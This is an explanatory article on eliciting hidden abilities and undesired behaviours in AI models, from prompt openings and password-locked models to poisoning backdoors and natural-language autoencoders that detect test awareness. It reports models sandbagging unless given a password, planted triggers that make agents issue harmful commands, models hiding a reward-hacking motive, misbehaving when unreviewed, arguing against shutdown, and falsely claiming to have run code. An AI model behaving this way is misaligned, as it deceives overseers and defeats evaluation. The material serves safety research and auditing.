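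A prompt's layout can matter as much as its notation. In Yandex's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base solved 38.1% of the LiveCodeBench problems after seeing one worked example, but its scores on reasoning tests without examples stayed close to zero. Like the solved sum in the earlier "2 + 2" example, the worked example must mainly have shown the model what kind of text to write. But no layout suits every model. Yandex's own model scored 60.4% without an example and 50.5% with one. Yandex notes that on hard problems an example can limit how long a model reasons. These comparisons are rough because the tests with and without examples also used different sampling settings.

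A difference of a few characters can change how often a model shows undesired behaviour. Wang and colleagues gave the Olmo base model 200 unsafe requests. It responded harmfully 42.4% of the time when its reply began with "Okay," on the same line, but only 0.2% of the time when the reply began with a full stop, line breaks and "Okay". In the published examples, the model went straight into instructions after the first opening, whereas after the second it reasoned about the request before answering. Such replies are too rare in web text to affect the average loss.

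### Hidden abilities in image generators

Image models make it easier to see when an ability appears. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step. The training set had 2,048 images each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. It had no small blue circles, so a model could draw them only if it had learned to control size and colour separately.

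With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. Two other methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps. The first, latent intervention, added or subtracted the parts of the model's activations that stood for particular concepts, such as blue. The second, over-prompting, exaggerated the colour in the input, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

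The researchers also replaced the prompt-processing component in earlier checkpoints with the one from the final model. The modified checkpoints drew small blue circles from about the same point in training at which the other two methods began to work. This suggests that the models had by then learned to draw the new combination but not yet to connect it to the prompt.

Neither the loss nor the accuracy under ordinary prompts showed when the ability appeared. A held-out set from the same source would also have lacked small blue circles.

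Incomplete descriptions widened the gap between over-prompting and ordinary prompting. In one experiment, Park and colleagues removed the colour word from half the prompts for red triangles and then asked for blue ones. Over-prompting worked every time after about 1,000 steps, but with ordinary prompts, three of the five runs still failed after 2,000.

The researchers also trained a model on celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, leaving out women with hats. Ordinary prompts did not produce images of women with hats within 2 million training steps, while latent interventions began to do so at around 500,000. The same pattern thus appears outside drawings of simple shapes, but most of the evidence comes from artificial images with two or three independent features, and real concepts often depend on one another in more complicated ways.

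### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned language models to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, finding faults in code and answering the multiple-choice questions of MMLU.

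| Method | How much of the hidden ability it recovered |
|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt, simple jailbreaks, guesses at the password | No gain, except from guesses very close to the password |
| Fine-tuning on one good answer | Often most of it, on tasks with long answers |
| Fine-tuning on a few hundred good answers | Most of it on MMLU |
| Fine-tuning on answers from a weaker model, Llama-7B | More than Llama-7B's own ability, but often far less than the full amount |
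| Training by reward, starting from fairly good answers | Most of it on writing code and finding faults |
| Training by reward, starting from very poor answers | Little or none |

A locked model solved about 3% of mathematics problems without the password and about 45% after training on 512 good answers. Fault-finding was an exception, because even many good answers didn't bring the model up to its level with the password. Training by reward failed on mathematics when the locked model imitated a model so weak that it almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

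Training on examples from one subject usually unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. Training on a subject that had never been locked helped much less.

The locks may have been unusually easy to open because Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the models to perform well before adding the locks by fine-tuning. They therefore also trained small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply simple functions one after another, and locked some of them from the start of training. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked later, but still only a small number. The researchers warn that real hidden abilities may depend on context in more complicated ways than a single password does, and may be harder to bring out.

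In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. They made the ability harder to recover than in earlier password-locked models by using circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the activations behind chosen outputs. They compared attempts to recover the ability by prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations as it runs.

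Hofstätter and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the full ability of models with either the ordinary lock or the new one, while steering failed to do so. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning worked against the new lock. Combining methods seemed to help, but they recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

The two studies got different results from prompting on multiple-choice questions. One likely reason is that Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their MMLU model to answer badly even when the prompt included a correctly solved question. How well a method works depends partly on how the model was trained to underperform, so neither study gives a success rate that an evaluator could apply to an ordinary model.

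### Does the prompt supply the ability?

If a model succeeds only with a contrived prompt, the prompt may have supplied the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that some prompts do this. In their example of translating single words from French to English, telling a model to imitate a professional translator is a fair test of whether it knows French, unlike giving it a French–English dictionary.

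Many prompts give away part of the answer. According to *ChessGPT* (2023), a chess-playing base model was much better at finding a checkmate when the prompt said there was one in a single move. The prompt doesn't name the move, but it rules out every move that isn't checkmate, and a real opponent wouldn't give that hint.

One way to check that a prompt isn't supplying the answers is to use one too short and general to contain them. Wang and colleagues gave Olmo-3-7B the same two-token opening for all 500 problems in MATH-500, and it raised the number solved by about 180. They chose the opening from 20 candidates by checking how well the model's own answers agreed, without looking at the correct ones. Choosing one of 20 options conveys at most 4.3 bits, far too few to encode 180 solutions.

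They also tested whether the meaning of the opening mattered. They took two copies of an Olmo checkpoint from before the last part of pre-training and trained both on the same 10 billion tokens, except that one copy's text had "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout. When responses began with "Chicken", the model trained on the original text solved 2.4% of the problems, and in one case it ignored the question and made up a problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited text solved 37.2%, about as many as it did with "Okay". Both models received the same prompt, so the difference must come from training.

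This rules out the idea that the word itself contributes the reasoning, but it does not show how much ability a model has that no known opening brings out. Wang and colleagues found no opening that helped Llama-3.1-8B. The model may have lacked the ability, or they may not have tried the right words.

Another control applies the same method to a model that should not have the ability yet. Exaggerating the colour did not produce small blue circles early in training, but it produced them consistently from about 6,000 steps. If the exaggerated prompt had been enough by itself, it would have worked earlier. However, the researchers knew which concepts to exaggerate and in which direction, and an evaluator would not know this for a behaviour that nobody suspects.

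A third approach avoids giving the model any outside answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had base models judge whether statements were true or solutions correct. When asked directly, the models often did no better than chance. The researchers then searched for a set of labels in which the model could predict each label from all the others, and which followed simple rules, such as that two different answers to a question can't both be right. On TruthfulQA and GSM8K, fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on the true ones.

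In a task invented to check the method, the better of two poems was always the one containing the word "sun". The method did no better than guessing, which shows that the procedure does not leak the right labels. But a large language model can surely tell whether a poem contains the word "sun". The method missed this ability because nothing in the task pointed to it.

When a prompt describes the behaviour it is meant to reveal, it is harder to tell a hidden ability from instruction-following. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) told chat models to listen to upset users and not to advise them unless asked. Another AI model scored the models' restraint on a ten-point scale. With the instruction, gpt-5 improved by 3.46 points and the older gpt-4.1 by 0.75, though two other AI judges put gpt-5's gain at only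 1.67 and 1.50. Huang and colleagues conclude that post-training had suppressed the ability in gpt-5 without removing it. That is plausible, but the instruction stated exactly what to do, so the result may be better evidence that gpt-5 follows instructions well than that it had a specific hidden skill.

The significance of an undesired behaviour depends on how much the prompt contributes. A model that repeats complete attack instructions pasted in by a user has added little, but if two ordinary words make it write the instructions itself, the model already contained them, and anybody who happens on those words can get them. Failed prompts are much weaker evidence than successful ones. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it is difficult to show that a model lacks an ability, because an untried prompt might still bring it out.

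## Behaviour that appears only after further training

Some behaviour stays rare until a model has had more training, and the extra training need not include examples of it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. They had tampered with 0.1% of the text so that a model would issue one harmful command whenever its input contained a trigger. They then trained each model on only clean data to be an agent that operates a computer by typing commands.

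The trigger was a kind of ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. The table shows the share of prompts containing the trigger for which the model produced the command at least once in 32 tries, averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | After pre-training | After the first stage of post-training | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 13.1% |
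| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 92.7% |

Nearly all the change came in the first stage, when the models learned the chat format from examples. Models with clean pre-training went through the same post-training and never produced the command, so post-training can't have taught it.

Before post-training, the behaviour was scarcely visible in the 1.7-billion-parameter models. But across the three runs of the largest models, the share of prompts that drew the command in 32 tries ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%, so a tester who had the trigger and tried each prompt 32 times would easily have caught one of these base models. On single tries, the average for this size rose from 3.8% before post-training to 48.7% after it. A second trigger, a rare string of characters, was weaker but better hidden. At 4 billion parameters, the share of prompts that drew the command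 in 32 tries rose from 0.4% to 13.1%.

Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the tampering. After pre-training, the altered 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Hu and colleagues report no held-out loss or perplexity, so the models may have differed slightly in loss. By the dilution rule, any gap on text without the trigger would come only from side effects.

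The study covers one fixed command and fairly small models. The command never appeared after post-training with only 250 altered documents, although that number was enough to produce gibberish in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

### Measuring how fast a model learns

Hu and colleagues knew that post-training had brought the behaviour out because they had clean models for comparison. A developer usually has just one model. If it does something new after fine-tuning, the training may have taught the behaviour or elicited it, and the final score looks the same either way. But a model should need much less training to show a behaviour it has already learned than to learn a new one.

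Donoway and colleagues measure this difference in bits, using a method called prequential (short for "predictive sequential") coding. Suppose that Alice has a list of questions with their answers, while Bob has only the questions. They have identical copies of a model and have agreed exactly how to train it. Alice sends Bob the answers as follows:

1. She encodes the first answer using the model's current probabilities. An answer with a probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit.
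2. Bob decodes the answer with his own copy of the model.
3. Both train their copies on that answer, so the copies stay identical.
4. They repeat these steps with the next answer, using the updated model.

The total length of Alice's messages is the sum of the losses, each measured before the model trains on the answer in question. Some of that length is unavoidable, because even the trained model can't predict new answers perfectly. Subtracting this part leaves the excess description length (EDL):

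$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on answer $i$ just before the model trains on it, $n$ is the number of answers, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's loss on held-out questions of the same kind. EDL measures the generalizable information the model has absorbed. It is the area on a learning curve between the losses during the first pass through the data and the final test loss.

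A useful check is to decide each answer by coin toss. Each answer then takes 1 bit to encode, both during training and in the test, so EDL is zero on average even if the model memorises the whole list. EDL can't be negative on average as long as no training step is expected to raise the test loss. Training too long on a small dataset breaks this condition, and a negative EDL then means the model has become worse at predicting new answers.

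### A five-example calculation

Suppose two models each give the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 25%. One has a latent ability and the other has none. Both train on five examples, with these invented losses in bits:

| | Latent ability | Absent ability |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before training on example 1 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| Example 2 | 0.5 | 1.98 |
| Example 3 | 0.2 | 1.96 |
| Example 4 | 0.1 | 1.94 |
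| Example 5 | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Sum | 2.9 | 9.81 |
| Final test loss | 0.1 | 1.907 |
| EDL | 2.9 − 5 × 0.1 = 2.4 | 9.81 − 5 × 1.907 ≈ 0.28 |

The second model, which started without the ability, has the lower EDL because it has hardly learned anything yet. Its test loss is still almost 2 bits, while the first model already gives the right answer a probability of 93%. A low EDL alone is therefore not a sign of a latent ability. The models should be compared by how many bits each needs to reach the same test loss.

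The second column follows a simple model of teaching from Donoway and colleagues, in which a task consists of separate concepts and the learner must see each one at least once. Here there are 100 concepts, and each question tests one of them at random. A question costs 2 bits if its concept is new and 0.1 bits if the model has seen it before. With more examples, the averages develop like this:

| Examples | Latent: total EDL | Latent: EDL per example | Absent: test loss | Absent: total EDL | Absent: EDL per example |
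|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.48 | 1.91 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 180 | 2.4 | 0.013 | 0.41 | 103 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 2.4 | 0.005 | 0.11 | 183 | 0.37 |

By 500 examples the two models predict almost equally well, but the second has absorbed about 76 times as much information. EDL per example falls from the start for the latent ability, while for the absent one it rises until the model has seen most of the concepts and then falls. Donoway and colleagues propose these patterns as the signatures of elicitation and teaching, respectively.

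The same measure applies to the earlier "2 + 2" case, in which one solved sum was enough to bring out the ability. If the model gives equal probability to eight ways of answering, each producing a different reply, the solved sum rules out seven of them, which takes 3 bits.

### How little training real models need

An earlier study by Donoway and others, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), limited the number of parameters that training could change. Adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands.

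A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each hold at most 1,600 bits, enough for 200 letters of text. That leaves little room for a new ability, so most of what the model needed must already have been in its other parameters. However, part of the gap may have been due to format. The study calls the method only a "potential route" to distinguishing elicitation from teaching.

*Bits That Count* (2026) applied EDL to several model families on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Elicitation required orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach much of its maximum performance.

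Controlled experiments can test whether prior knowledge causes this difference. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, reduced the information it needed for a later task by a factor of about 10 to 100. The model's learning curve changed from the shape expected for teaching to the one expected for elicitation. When they shuffled the answers, EDL fell to nearly zero. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation between fast learning and presumed knowledge, because the researchers supplied the knowledge.

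The number of trainable parameters matters too. Many developers fine-tune a model by training only an adapter, a small set of added parameters. Donoway and colleagues found that adapters performed worse than full fine-tuning once they had to absorb more than roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation, or more than about 1 bit in teaching. They have no theory that predicts these thresholds.

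### What can distort a learning curve

Learning a format can make the loss fall steeply, which can look like elicitation. Suppose the training answers all have the form "The answer is 42", with a number between 1 and 100. At first, a model's loss might be 4 bits on each of the three opening words and 6.6 bits on the number, or 18.6 bits in all. After a few examples, it predicts the opening words perfectly and the loss drops to 6.6 bits, but it still guesses the number at random.

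Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand. However, a model may not show an undesired behaviour until it learns the format. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, pre-training had already linked the trigger to the command, but models of the two larger sizes produced the command much more often after learning to reply in a chat. An evaluator who removes the effect of format from the score should still check what the model does once it has learned the format.

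EDL also depends on the training method. If the model with the latent ability were trained at a lower learning rate, its five losses might be 2.0, 1.7, 1.4, 1.1 and 0.8 bits. Further passes through the same examples could still bring its test loss down to 0.1 bits. The EDL would be 7.0 − 0.5, or 6.5 bits, nearly three times the earlier figure for the same ability in the same model. Comparisons therefore need the same optimiser, learning rate and other settings. Even with identical fine-tuning, two checkpoints can respond differently, as Wen and colleagues found with insecure code.

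The order and choice of examples add noise, which matters a great deal when there are only five. Averaging over several samples reduces this noise, but it doesn't show how a model improved its predictions, because EDL would be the same whether the model really understood the task or used a superficial pattern that happened to work on the test set.

### Fine-tuning a fraction of the parameters

Much undesired behaviour is more an inclination than an ability. Almost any chat model can write flattery, so an auditor needs to know whether the model is inclined to do so in situations nobody has tested. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such inclinations by training models on blatant examples of a behaviour while updating only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. They expected a model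 that already showed the behaviour in some situations to adopt it more readily than one that did not.

In most experiments, training ran for 100 steps, and another AI model scored how strongly the answers to new prompts showed the behaviour. Because some behaviours are harder to learn than others, Kane and colleagues often divided this score by the score after training all the adapter's parameters:

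$$R = \frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p}{\text{score after training all of them}}$$

A model that scores 32 with partial training and 50 with full training has an $R$ of 0.64.

They first built five test models from Qwen3-8B, an open chat model, and planted a different behaviour in each: praising faulty reasoning, ignoring obvious risks, leaving tasks unfinished, arguing against the shutdown of AI systems, or recommending tempting short-term choices. Each model misbehaved when its instructions said that nobody would review its replies. Each also had a control trained on the same kinds of prompt but with only good answers. They made ten attempts to expose the behaviours by writing the start of a reply or assigning the model another persona, but couldn't tell the test models from their controls.

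After limited-parameter fine-tuning on 450 examples that did not include the trigger, with 5% of the parameters trained, every test model showed its behaviour more strongly than its control. The gap was usually widest when 3% to 10% of the parameters were trained. It was smaller when too few were trained for either model to learn the behaviour, or when so many were trained that both learned it.

Next, the researchers dropped the controls and trained each test model on examples of all five behaviours. Four of the five models recovered nearly all of their own hidden behaviour with 5% of the parameters, but not the other behaviours. The exception was the model that left tasks unfinished, a behaviour that all five models struggled to learn, possibly because it involved long lists rather than prose.

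The examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues took seven models from AuditBench, a collection of test models that other researchers had built from Qwen3-14B and trained not to confess. For one model, which was sceptical of particular AI laws, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and urged rapid release. All seven models differed from Qwen3-14B, most clearly at 10% to 20% of the parameters. These were favourable cases, because Kane and colleagues had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly. Qwen3-14B was also a looser control than those in the first experiment, because it had not been through the extra training the seven had received.

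Two tests concerned behaviour that nobody had planted:

| Model | Known behaviour | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27b-it | Apparent distress after several turns of conversation | Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemma needed 15–25% of the adapter's parameters to match full training; the others fell short even at 25% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Claiming to have run code that it had not run | Angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, in the same model | At 5%, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two |

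The second result agrees with an earlier large search, which found prompts that led this model to make false claims about running code but none that produced angry outbursts or drug advice. Another explanation is that safety training made those two behaviours especially hard to learn. Dividing by the score after full training may not fully correct for this, since the difficulty could matter more when few parameters can change.

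Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm. All twelve planted behaviours produced some separation, but even if they were a random sample of hidden behaviours, that result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 22%. No fixed fraction of parameters or value of $R$ counts as a positive result. Gemma needed 15–25% of the parameters in the comparison with other models, but only 5% in a separate comparison with two unrelated behaviours, answering in Greek and mentioning birds.

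The method needs examples of the suspected behaviour and doesn't identify the trigger. An auditor could find that a model readily learns to make false claims about running code, but not find out when it makes them. Similarly, Hofstätter and colleagues used fine-tuning to recover abilities in password-locked models without the password, but they knew which abilities to look for.

### Forecasting what larger models will do

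Fine-tuning can also help predict an ability that no current model shows when prompted. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied how to predict when models will cross the loss threshold for a task if every model so far performs at chance. They found that models fine-tuned on the task began to beat chance at a higher pre-training loss, so the ability appeared in weaker models. More fine-tuning data raised this threshold further.

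They turned the pattern into a forecast by fine-tuning checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on varying amounts of data. The fitted curve for accuracy is flat until the pre-training loss $L$ falls below a threshold $E$, then rises in a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} = A\,\max\big(E(D) - L,\; 0\big) + B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

$D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and $A$, $B$, $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants fitted to the results. To predict when a model would succeed without fine-tuning, the researchers set $D$ to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. They then checked the prediction against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

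On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. The next table shows how much more training computation went into the first successful model than into the largest model needed for a good forecast.

| Benchmark | Lead in training computation |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
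| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues contrast these short leads with the 1,000-fold lead that OpenAI reported for an ability already visible in smaller models. In a further test on difficult programming problems, they predicted that the LLaMA 2 family would begin to succeed about 0.15 nats below the loss of its 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that this would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats would change the estimated size by a factor of roughly three. Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model that large, so nobody could check the forecast.

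Snell and colleagues did not know why the threshold moves. Fine-tuning may bring out an ability that the checkpoint already has, or it may speed up a change that further pre-training would have caused later. Part of the apparent gain can come from trivial patterns, such as always giving the most common answer in the training data, which scores 2.6% on GSM8K. They added an extra constant to some fits to account for this, but it made little difference to the forecasts. They also warned that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

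Chance limits any forecast for a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared several small Pythia models, each trained ten times with different random seeds. The same ability appeared at different times in different versions of a model, though earlier on average in larger models. Some versions of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, but all ten versions of the 160-million-parameter model did.

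Signals from inside a model may reduce uncertainty about a particular training run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and tracked a component that attends to the previous token. Induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, depends on this component. The time when the component formed predicted when induction would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a typical lead of 975 steps, about 15% of training.

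In a second experiment, Howe prevented the models from learning induction and trained them on an artificial language in which the component was useful for something else. The component still formed, producing a false alarm in all ten runs. A stricter signal, which combined the component with other parts of the mechanism, produced no false alarms. This kind of forecast requires a named ability and a known mechanism, and researchers do not know the mechanism behind most undesired behaviours.

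## What reconstruction accuracy shows, for images and for a model's own activations

A model that reconstructs an image or an activation has to match a long list of numbers, whereas a language model has to find one correct token at each position. The reconstruction score adds up the squared errors across the list, so it depends mostly on the features that vary most. A reconstruction can leave out a feature that varies little and still score almost as well, even if that feature determines what the image shows or what a network does next.

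### Small details in images

Suppose a network compresses and rebuilds a road photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. A distant pedestrian covers 200 of the 50,176 pixels. If the network replaces the pedestrian with plain road and is wrong by 0.2 on each of those pixels, the mean squared error is 0.00016. If it keeps the pedestrian but makes the whole picture 0.02 too bright, the error is 0.0004, two and a half times as much, although few people would notice the change in brightness.

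In 2024, Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun tested how much this matters for recognising objects, in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features for Perception*. They ranked the directions in which images vary by how much variation each accounts for. The top directions are mostly broad areas of light and colour, and the bottom ones are mostly fine edges and textures. They then kept only the top or bottom directions of each image and trained a classifier on the result. The images came from TinyImageNet, which has 200 kinds of object, so guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

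| Directions kept | Share of pixel variance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 90% | 45% |
| Bottom | 20% | 55% |

The two sets overlap a little, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The bottom set would reconstruct the image very poorly, but it was more useful for naming the object. Balestriero and LeCun argue that a network trained to reconstruct learns the top directions first and the useful ones last, which would explain why masked autoencoders need to train for so long.

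The experiment shows where the useful information lies, but it doesn't show that training by reconstruction fails to capture it. After fine-tuning, the largest masked autoencoder that He and colleagues built reached 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a set of images showing 1,000 kinds of object. Hiding patches makes the task harder than copying, and Balestriero and LeCun prove that masking can help where adding random noise to every pixel does not. In 2025, Balestriero and others compared reconstructing an image's pixels with predicting a learned summary of the image, and concluded that predicting the summary is preferable when irrelevant features are large. So reconstruction can be a good way to train a network even though the reconstruction score is a poor measure of what the network has learned.

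### The same arithmetic for activations

Researchers who study the inside of language models use reconstruction scores too, usually the fraction of variance explained (FVE). Suppose the activations vary along uncorrelated directions with variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$, and a reconstruction is perfect except that it always replaces direction $j$ with its average. Then

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

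If direction $j$ carries 0.1% of the variance, FVE falls from 1 to 0.999.

The rest of the network may still rely heavily on that direction. Suppose a decision, such as whether to refuse a request, depends on 0.1 times a large feature with variance 0.999 plus 10 times a small feature with variance 0.001. The large feature contributes $0.1^2 \times 0.999$, or about 0.01, to the variance of the decision, and the small one contributes $10^2 \times 0.001$, or 0.1. The small feature accounts for 91% of the variation in the decision, yet a reconstruction that omits it still has an FVE of 0.999.

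Rare features are even easier to lose. If a trigger affects one activation in a million, and the reconstruction of that activation is no better than guessing the mean, FVE falls by only about 0.000001 under the dilution rule. Real tools have far larger reconstruction errors than this. An FVE of 0.7 leaves out 30% of the variance, enough for 300 features that carry 0.1% each.

### Sparse autoencoders

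A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. Researchers then give a direction a label, such as "apologies", based on the texts in which it is most active. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training rewards reconstruction from a few directions, whether or not any of them means anything to a person.

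Better scores do not reliably make sparse autoencoders more useful. *SAEBench* (2025) compared more than 200 of them on eight measures. Gains on the usual measures, which weigh reconstruction against the number of directions used, often did not carry over to practical tasks. One design scored slightly worse than others on the usual measures but was much better at separating concepts.

Also in 2025, a team at Google DeepMind found that simple linear probes were better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoders at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful request. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on practical problems where it could measure progress.

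### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar one. It uses two modified copies of the model under study and works as follows:

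1. The researchers run text through the original model, which stays fixed, and copy the activation at one layer and one token.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives this activation in the place where a word would normally go. It writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and produces a vector.
4. The training program measures the squared distance between this vector and the original activation. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the distance, and rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to a small one.

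If $h$ is an activation, $\bar{h}$ the average activation and $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction from the text, the score is

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}.$$

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early runs without initial training on example explanations, the text sometimes turned into gibberish while FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they ask Claude to read passages and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, then train both copies on these guesses. This brings FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. During later training by reward, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned in the warm start. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

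### What NLAs found in audits

An NLA can suggest causes that nobody had thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the user's message gave any plausible hint of it. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

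They also used NLAs to check whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, the model declined to blackmail the engineer and voiced no suspicion, but an NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

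To measure test awareness systematically, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the explanation of any of them referred to a test. The share of responses counted as aware exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The next table gives three of the rates from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers.

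| Setting | Responses with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Ordinary conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

These percentages depend on the number of tokens examined. If each token had an independent 0.6% chance of showing signs of awareness, 26% of responses would show them at least once in a sample of 50 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rates to compare settings, not as the probability that the model believes it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because a sample of 50 tokens can easily miss the relevant passage in a response of several thousand.

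No one can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers varied conditions that should affect that belief. Measured awareness was higher in tests than in real use. It rose when they added a vector for "being tested" to the activations, and fell when they subtracted it. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations they tried, though some of the differences were within the noise. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they point out that a state representing artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way, so these checks don't show that the state is a belief about being tested.

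The audit of a test model had a known right answer because its developers had planted the behaviour. They had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. The test model developed dozens of odd habits as a result, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and an AI auditor had to discover the motive behind them. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

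Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, including the one about chocolate, but not the idea of exploiting a reward model. The NLA and the sparse autoencoder had both trained on general text that did not mention the planted motive. But the NLA started as a copy of the test model, so its parameters already contained the planted knowledge, and its training seems to have elicited it.

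The choice of layer also mattered a lot. An NLA that read a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while one that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits. An auditor of an ordinary model would not know in advance which layer to read.

### High scores with false explanations

Explanations from NLAs often contain invented details. For example, when Opus 4.6 read an extract about Korean dynastic history, its NLA named a historical source that wasn't in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of a text's theme were more reliable than specific details. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

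In August 2026, a group of researchers tested whether NLAs with a high FVE make fewer false claims. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and trained two NLAs that differed only in the warm start. One learned from Claude's usual guesses, and the other learned from guesses in which Claude had been asked to make every statement false. An AI judge then checked the NLAs' claims against the text Qwen had been reading.

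| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after training by reward | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after training by reward | 7.6% | 0.7% |

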